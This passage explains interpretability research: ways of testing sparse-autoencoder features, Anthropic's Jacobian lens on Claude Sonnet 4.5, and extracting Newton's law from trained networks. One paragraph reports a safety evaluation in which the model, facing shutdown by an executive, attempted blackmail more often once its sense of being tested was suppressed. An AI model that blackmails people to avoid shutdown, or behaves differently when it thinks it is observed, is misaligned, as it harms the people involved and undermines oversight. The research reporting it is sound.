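The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second term penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three toy directions, with all constants at 0. For the activation (4, 3), the encoder gives z = (4, 3, 0), the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), and the loss is 0 + 7λ.

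Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z, BatchTopK applies this kind of limit across a batch of activations, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The underlying idea comes from neuroscience and signal processing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers in the 1990s broke photographs of natural scenes into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

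### From a direction to a name

A trained autoencoder returns numbered directions. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, gives the model ten such texts with the activating words highlighted and asks what concept or pattern the direction detects.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. Anthropic's researchers then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when they set it to a very high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Changing the feature changed the model's behavior, but one memorable feature is weak evidence about millions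 of others, so researchers needed a way to check feature names in bulk.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a common version of the check. GPT-4o mini named each feature from up to 15 texts. A second copy of the model then received the name and 100 other texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, and predicted which ones activated it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

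This test barely penalizes names that are too broad. If a feature responds only to racehorses, the name "horses" will still score well, because few of the 50 random texts mention any horses. A name based on the strongest examples can also miss part of what a feature does. *SAGE* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that name a feature in a single pass, without testing rival explanations.

Another flaw in some scoring data is a clue that lets a scorer do well without using the feature's name. In a variant known as fuzzing, the scorer sees a text with certain words marked and judges whether those words activated the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a rule that ignores the name and checks only whether the middle word is marked beats language-model scorers on their own stored test items. The scorers don't seem to have relied on this clue much, and names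 do carry information. On texts without the clue, predictions from the real names correlated at 0.331 with the features' activations, compared with 0.013 for names shuffled between features.

### A dictionary with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the learned dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

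The researchers compared recovery with explained variance, the usual measure of how well an autoencoder copies activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always returning the average activation.

When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

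With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all feature activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the features in the dictionary. The features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones, but the same four designs ranked in a similar order on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where TopK was again the best.

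### Random directions with good scores

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed fixed at random values, so training could change only the decoder and each feature's threshold. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, the fully trained version should score much better than the other three.

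The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 features active at a time, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the probing test, the researchers picked the feature that best separated texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. They then measured how accurately that feature alone identified the property. For causal editing, they took a sentence such as "Paris is in France", replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. On the naming test,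 the trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the version with the decoder near its random start scored 0.87 (0.88 elsewhere in the paper).

In the paper's summary, the handicapped autoencoders score 0.87 on naming against 0.90 for the trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These are the scores of the best handicapped version on each test, and no single version matched the trained one on all three. Across all the models and layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so the paper's word "match" is too strong. But the differences are small, given that the handicapped versions used partly random dictionaries.

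The version with a movable decoder is also less random than it sounds, but the decoder's freedom to move explains only a small part of the result. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to it, enough to lean noticeably towards something meaningful. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

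The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so its baseline is about 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing. On Llama-3-8B, one version with a fixed random decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485. The trained autoencoder scored only 0.527, so the test hardly measured anything on that model. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the test was more informative, a fixed random decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained version's gain over 0.5. Learned directions helped considerably on this test, more than the raw scores suggest.

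One reason random dictionaries can do well is their size. Among 73,728 features, a few will line up with sentiment or programming language by chance, and a probing test uses only the best one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary made directly from a model's output weights, without training, that kept 92% to 100% of a trained autoencoder's above-chance probing accuracy. Size also helps with copying. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder that could pick 16 of 1,024 random directions explained 78% of the variance in one set of satellite-data vectors, compared with 70% for the 16 components a statistician would normally use. On another set, though, training reduced the unexplained share of the variance from 47% to 8.4%.

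The other reason is that Gemma has already learned to give similar texts similar activation vectors, so even a random direction will tend to pick out texts that have something in common. One handicapped autoencoder's feature was named "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". That name may correctly describe when the feature is active, but it doesn't follow that Gemma uses the direction as a unit.

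If a dictionary with random parts can score 0.87, a score of 0.90 can't show that a dictionary contains the network's own features. But two dictionaries with the same average score can still have different features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and don't pass judgment on sparse autoencoders themselves.

Other tests do find a difference. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), dictionaries with random decoders did much worse than trained ones when researchers used a few features to control how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Ann, Tom and the peach. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used learned directions as the starting point for a slower search for the true features. Their initial match to those features was 0.87, compared with 0.30 for random directions. The learned dictionaries were poor on their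 own, but they clearly contained some of the right structure.

### Changing one thing in a picture

A stricter test can start from concepts that people have already labelled. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using photographs labelled for details of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, or for everyday objects, such as umbrellas.

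For each label, they looked for the feature that was active on most of the images with that label and few of the others. They also allowed small groups of features, because an autoencoder might represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. To build a group, they picked the best feature, removed the images it accounted for, and repeated this on the remaining images until the group had three features or adding another no longer helped.

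A feature that matches a label may respond to something that merely occurs alongside what the label names. One feature that matched "sports ball" was active on tennis scenes generally, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. A pair earns one point if the features for "spotted" switch on and another if the features for "plain" switch off. Changes in the wrong direction lose points. The score for the bird dataset is the average over 2,933 pairs. For the other dataset, the researchers made 2,534 pairs in which an object disappears.

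Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than an untrained one on both the matching and the editing test, and the untrained one's editing score was close to zero. These results are direct evidence that training produces features that respond to properties people can name. Three existing measures did not reliably distinguish the trained autoencoders from the untrained one, and one gave the untrained one a higher score.

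The test by Klotz and colleagues doesn't overturn the results on Gemma, because it compared trained autoencoders with a completely untrained one, a much weaker baseline than an autoencoder with only half of its directions fixed. The test also covers only the concepts on the list, and the edited pictures aren't perfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter and rejected about 10%. Even the trained autoencoders performed well below simple probes trained on the labels, which means that much of the information in the image models never became a separate feature or a small group of features.

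### What happens when a feature is removed

The picture test shows what turns a feature on, but a name is often also a prediction about how the feature affects the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features active on at least 90% of examples of a task, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that followed it, and then set these features to zero.

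Small groups of features can have a large and specific effect on what the model does. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of random words, and the model had to label a new list correctly. Removing nine features out of about 65,000 cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine control features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The chosen features mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder design, although the drop was sometimes only a few percentage points.

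The features' effects were rarely consistent from one text to another. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the scores for every possible next token. If a feature worked like a fixed instruction, such as "make France more likely", removing it would always push the scores in the same direction. Only three of the 239 features from the copying, labelling, rule and translation tasks did this. Among the features that help Gemma recall which country a city is in, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did. About a fifth of the country features had effects confined to a few directions, but most showed no simple pattern.

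In the copying tasks, a variable would be expected to have inconsistent effects. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama help to produce "ks" in one puzzle and something else in the next. A feature with a similar function would also change different scores each time, so its function can be stable even when its effects are not. However, inconsistent effects make a name like "France", based on the texts that activate a feature, a poor guide to the effect of turning that feature up or down. These results come from one layer of one model and depend on strict cutoffs for what counts as a consistent direction.

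### One network, several dictionaries

The training loss doesn't depend on whether features match human concepts. In the toy network, the loss for the striped horse was 7λ, from 4 units of horse and 3 of striped. Suppose the dictionary has room for a fourth direction, (0.8, 0.6). Five units of it give (4, 3) exactly, with a loss of only 5λ. If striped horses are common enough, the autoencoder can reduce its loss by learning a feature for "zebra" and leaving "horse" and "striped" off whenever a zebra appears.

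When properties that occur together merge into one feature, as horse and striped do in "zebra", researchers call it feature composition. In feature absorption, a general feature develops gaps that more specific ones fill, so the "horse" feature is active for every horse except zebras. In feature splitting, one concept breaks into several features, such as separate ones for racehorses, ponies and toy horses. The outcome depends on the size of the dictionary, the design and how often properties occur together in the data. For some designs in the bird and object experiments, larger dictionaries matched the labels more closely but responded less reliably when one detail of a picture changed.

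The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same autoencoder twice on the same activations may produce different concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run, and notes that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change to the training method that makes the results of separate runs more similar.

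Even within one dictionary, a feature may depend on wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. For rare features, the chance of staying active fell from about 65% to 50% as k, the number of features allowed to be active at once, rose from 32 to 128, although the autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations more accurately. A rare feature often barely makes the top k, so a small change in wording can put another feature ahead of it. Some of these features may properly track wording, but a feature taken to represent a meaning should stay active when the text is paraphrased.

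A dictionary of features is therefore one way of dividing up what a network represents, and another dictionary might draw the boundaries elsewhere. If researchers publish a dictionary, anyone can still test whether feature 4,021, named "deadlines", is active on texts about deadlines, and reject the name if it isn't. A claim that the network itself has a concept of deadlines needs more evidence: similar features in other dictionaries, the right response when only the deadline in a text changes, and an effect on the output that random features with similar activity don't have. A missing feature is harder to interpret, because a network whose dictionary has no "zebra" feature may still represent zebras well by combining "horse" and "striped".

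## The Jacobian lens: reading a model's activations as words

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered directions that someone then has to name. The Jacobian lens instead starts with a language model's vocabulary and finds, for each word or piece of a word, the direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to produce it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They mostly studied one of the company's commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that these directions make up a small part of the model's activations but often carry the unwritten steps between a question and its answer.

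### From an activation to a list of words

If a researcher slightly changes one number in the running vector at a middle layer, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector, both at that position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. It lists how much each number in the final vector changes per unit of change in each number of the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

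J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and all positions t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the running vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. To read a new activation h from layer ℓ, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying h by J_ℓ replaces the remaining layers and gives the final vector that h would tend to produce. The norm step rescales this vector, as the model does before producing its output. W_U, the model's own output table, gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The result is a ranked list of tokens, and researchers usually look at the top 10 or 25.

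The averaging matters because an activation has different effects in different prompts. An activation that stands for "spider" might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "silk" more likely in a question about webs. Over a thousand prompts, these effects mostly average out, leaving a general tendency to make the model write "spider".

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the output table takes the score for "horse" from the first and the score for "teapot" from the second. In one prompt, adding 1 to the second number at a middle layer adds 3 to the final vector's first number and 2 to its second. In another prompt, the same change adds 1 to the first and subtracts 2 from the second. On average, it adds 2 to the first number and nothing to the second. Suppose also that adding 1 to the middle layer's first number always adds 1 to the final vector's second number and does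 nothing else. The lens then turns the activation (1, 3) into (6, 1), so "horse" tops the list.

An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the output table directly to the middle layer. It would read (1, 3) as 1 for "horse" and 3 for "teapot". It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is roughly true near the end of a network but not earlier. In one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars as the subject of a question to answer "red". The Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" from earlier to later layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before that.

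A third method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's final output. On the same prompt, it gave "red" from the early layers on and ranked "Mars" lower. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which is the usual measure. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because the next token can be read from the output, and they wanted to find the steps before it. On questions with a hidden step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

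### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the running vector has numbers, so a large enough combination of word directions can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of directions. Their J-space contains the activations of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

where each v is the direction for one token, no amount a is negative, and k is usually at most 25. This is the kind of sparse sum that an autoencoder looks for, but with the vocabulary as a ready-made dictionary. The J-space component of an activation is the closest point of this form, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

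In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 word directions are typically active at once in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. Several of the 25 often relate to the same idea. For example, after the model read "shark", its list of active words included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared near the top of its lists of active words at any time, even when the researchers pooled all the middle layers.

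### Naming a concept and holding it in mind

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space affects what the model reports by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions by measuring how much of each the activation contained and exchanging the amounts, leaving everything else the same. For example, 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would become 1 and 5. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

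This is less surprising than it sounds, because the method picks out directions that make the model produce particular words. The other experiments test whether the directions do anything else.

In one of them, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the list at several layers. When the silent task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the list contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". When the fruit or the sum wasn't mentioned, these words almost never reached the top.

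But mentioning the topic in the prompt worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it had about the same effect as mentioning it. The rate fell well below that level only when the prompt described the topic as irrelevant. So the instruction does affect the list, but much of what looks like deliberate control comes from the model having just read the word.

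### Swapping a step in the reasoning

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs, without writing "spider". The word appeared in the lists at middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions of this type, a swap with a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

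The direction for "ant" might have contained a little of "6", so the swap could have inserted the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the hidden step had to happen earlier in the network than swaps of the answer to have an effect, which fits a process that finds the animal first and then uses it to get the answer.

They also measured each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

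| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item reaches the top five outputs | Two-step question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the measured concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the measured concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6% to 7% of the measured concept's variance in the naming task and about 10% to 15% in the questions. The second column is the better evidence because the swapped word never appears in the answer, so simply making the model more likely to produce that word can't explain the result. The last row is harder to interpret because holding the J-space component at its original value keeps the old concept in place, where it competes with the new one. The 6% result shows which part has more influence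 when the two conflict, but not that the rest would have no effect by itself.

If a word direction works like a symbol, the same swap should also work whatever the question is about. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly active, so the model may represent small numbers in a form that doesn't match the words for them.

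### What survives without the J-space

Some tasks depend on a fact but don't use the direction for its word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one in its activations. The model then called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when one sentence of the passage was in French.

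Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to keep track of the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

To suppress the J-space more generally, they removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that the test would affect the reasoning more than the output. Of the 14 tasks they tried, five were almost unaffected even by the heaviest version:

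- multiple-choice questions
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
- judging sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is acceptable English

Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

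Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to automatic versus flexible processing, but they cannot predict which group a new task will fall into. A simpler difference is that in all five tasks where performance held up, the model picks an answer from a few options or from the text it was given, while in most of the others it has to come up with its own words. Removing word directions might be expected to hurt that second kind of task most. Leaving the most likely next tokens alone helps to prevent this, but only for the next word, and a summary or a sonnet depends on many words after it. The Spanish passages are better evidence for the distinction between automatic and flexible processing, because the model still wrote whole sentences normally but failed on answers of one or two words.

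### How close these states are to symbols

Like symbols, the word directions have names that people can read, and each can serve different purposes in the model, even across languages. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, swapping the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

They are also somewhat all-or-nothing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that the lens scores are "spiky", with a few tokens far above the others, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input vectors of two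 country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blend. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly. The switch was sharper in the J-space component, but the rest of the activation also developed one, so it isn't unique to the word directions. Amounts still matter, because doubling the strength of a swap made it work more often.

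The lists lack syntax, which Smolensky designed his role vectors to supply. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and they suspect that the model adds structure that the lens can't detect. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that a model might have separate states for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Both might appear in the list as "dog". A role variable like the A that Yang and colleagues found in Llama has no obvious corresponding word.

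Butlin and his co-authors accept that the experiments reveal a set of states that the model can report and reason with. They are less sure that these states belong to a single mechanism, as the phrase "global workspace" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues had argued for a single mechanism partly from the network's weights, since feed-forward blocks amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Butlin's group replies that a method that selects directions for their influence on later outputs will tend to find influential directions, whether or not they have anything else in common. Dehaene and Naccache see many of the functional ingredients of consciousness in Claude, while Butlin's group remains very uncertain whether language models have any experiences.

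### What the list leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to it. This variant could identify "photosynthesis", and using it to swap the composer of *Swan Lake* for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of the steps leading to it.

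In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The model may have formed no concepts there that it could put into words, or an average over so many later layers may be too crude to find them. Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to the researchers.

Most of what a sparse autoencoder finds also lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues checked which autoencoder features line up with only a few word directions. After they set aside features that only predict the next token, the share that lined up never rose above about 15%. The others included features for the loop variable in code and for section headings in academic papers. Many are bookkeeping of this kind, which someone who reads only the lists will miss, even though it can affect the output, as the line lengths did.

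### Checking a word in the list

Once a researcher has J_ℓ, producing a list of words takes one matrix multiplication per layer and the model's usual output step, so two people with the same model and J_ℓ will get the same list. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude, because the company doesn't publish the model's weights. It has released its code and prompts, and it points readers to an online demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model for the invited commentaries.

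A reader can check whether a word already occurs in the prompt or is about to appear in the output, and whether it persists across neighbouring layers and positions. These checks don't show that the model uses the word. "Spanish" appeared in the lists about equally often when the model was naming the language and when it was continuing the text, but swapping it affected only the naming.

A word in the lists also doesn't have to be true of the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lists, but the instruction barely changed the reading of a probe that could tell the two languages apart and had its J-space component removed. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that the model had mistaken the language. A word that is true of the text can also rank low. A sentence in the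 past tense strongly affected a similar probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the list.

Removing a word and observing how the model's behavior changes is a better test of whether the word matters. In one safety evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As it read them, the lens's lists included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that it had classed the scenario as a test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 words of this kind. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The words therefore seem to matter, but the comparison was with runs in which nothing was removed, so some of the change could come from disturbing so many directions at once.

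Another case shows how easily a word can suggest a story. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" came near the top of the list in 82% of trials. The rate was 30% for the model before it was trained to be an assistant, and zero when the instruction was to think about the topic. Anthropic writes that it is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The full paper suggests this only tentatively, because the word might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Testing this would require trials in which the model obeyed the instruction, but these were rare because the forbidden topic turned up in nearly every trial.

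## Planetary orbits: extracting a law from a trained network

The Jacobian lens turns activations into single words and doesn't show how the words are related. A physical law consists mostly of relations between quantities, so extracting one from a network requires a formula. Planetary orbits make a good test because the right answer is known. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between every two bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's explanation, or neither.

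### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression is a search for both the form of a formula and its constants. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the program adjusts only the constants. A symbolic regression program can't try every formula, because ten symbols make ten billion strings of length ten. Instead, it builds candidates from numbers, variables and operations, keeps the better ones, and alters or recombines them.

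Suppose someone measures a force of 16.1 at a distance of 1, 3.9 at a distance of 2, and 1.0 at a distance of 4. Writing r for the distance, a search might produce these candidates:

| Formula | Length in symbols | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 42.8 |
| 14 / r | 3 | 6.8 |
| 16 / (r × r) | 5 | 0.007 |
| 35.47 − r × (22.95 − 3.583 × r) | 9 | almost 0 |

The longest formula fits best because its three constants can match any three points. At a distance of 8, however, it predicts a force of about 81, while the inverse-square formula predicts 0.25. Symbolic regression programs therefore weigh accuracy against length. PySR, the open-source program used in the orbit studies below, scores a formula by how much accuracy it gains over the previous candidate relative to the length it adds. Going from the second formula to the third reduces the error about a thousandfold and adds two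 symbols. Going to the fourth adds four more symbols and removes an error that was already tiny.

### A network with a place for the force

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this method to NASA data on 31 bodies, made up of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data included positions and velocities every half hour for 33 years. They trained a network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

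They used a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and each of the 465 pairs as a connection. One small neural network, f, handles every pair. It takes the displacement between two bodies and a learned number m for each of them, and returns a vector. The program then adds up the vectors for each body and divides by that body's own number:

acceleration of body i = (1/mᵢ) × sum over every other body j of f(mᵢ, mⱼ, displacement between i and j)

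Training adjusted f and the 31 numbers together until the accelerations matched the data. Nobody supplied the masses, except that the Sun's number was set to 1 to fix the scale. On the last three years, the average squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, though the predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months.

Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 examples of what went into f and what came out. It tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best score was

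F = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement, r is its length, and G is a constant that the search also estimated. Dividing **r** by r³ leaves a force that falls with the square of the distance, so this is Newton's law of gravitation.

The learned numbers were rough estimates of the masses, with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced f with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it affects the data only through the planet's pull on its neighbours, and Mercury and Venus have no moons to pull on.

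### What the architecture supplied

The division by mᵢ builds in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. The program also builds in his third law by computing one vector for each pair of bodies and giving it opposite signs for the two. The network's design also rests on the assumptions that forces come from pairs, that they add up, and that only relative positions matter. Lemos and colleagues rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space would be special, and used logarithms to handle the huge range of distances and forces. They say the recovery was possible only because of assumptions like these.

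These assumptions make the search much smaller. A single formula for the Earth's acceleration would need 30 terms, one for each other body, and would be far too long to find. The network splits the problem into pairs, so PySR only has to find one short expression in two masses and a displacement.

The researchers also didn't need a probe to locate the force, because the program adds the outputs of f and divides the sum by a mass, which makes those outputs act as forces. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had pointed out this correspondence. In this network, people assigned the role of force in advance, and training determined only how the force depends on mass and distance.

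The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. This is a success for physics, but it also means that the formula doesn't describe f exactly, since an exact description would drift in the same way as the network. The formula gives the law that f approximates, but doesn't show how the layers inside f compute the approximation.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues, who tested Othello networks with coin-toss labels, also trained a transformer on orbits without building in any mechanics. It had 109 million parameters and learned from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, and the transformer learned to predict the next token. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

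The transformer has no component that outputs a force, so Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a small amount of this fine-tuning should have been enough. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions in others. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points, which they called galaxies. Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses:

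| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor that averages the two most similar training examples. PySR recovered Newton's law from this predictor's outputs in all five samples, so the task was feasible with the right information.

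Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it lacks the correct law. All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned model. PySR returns its best candidate even when no short formula fits, and small changes in the data can then produce a completely different one. The strange formulas show that the predictions follow no simple law that PySR could find, but there is no reason to think that the transformer computes expressions such as the cosine of a cosine.

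### Two replies from 2026

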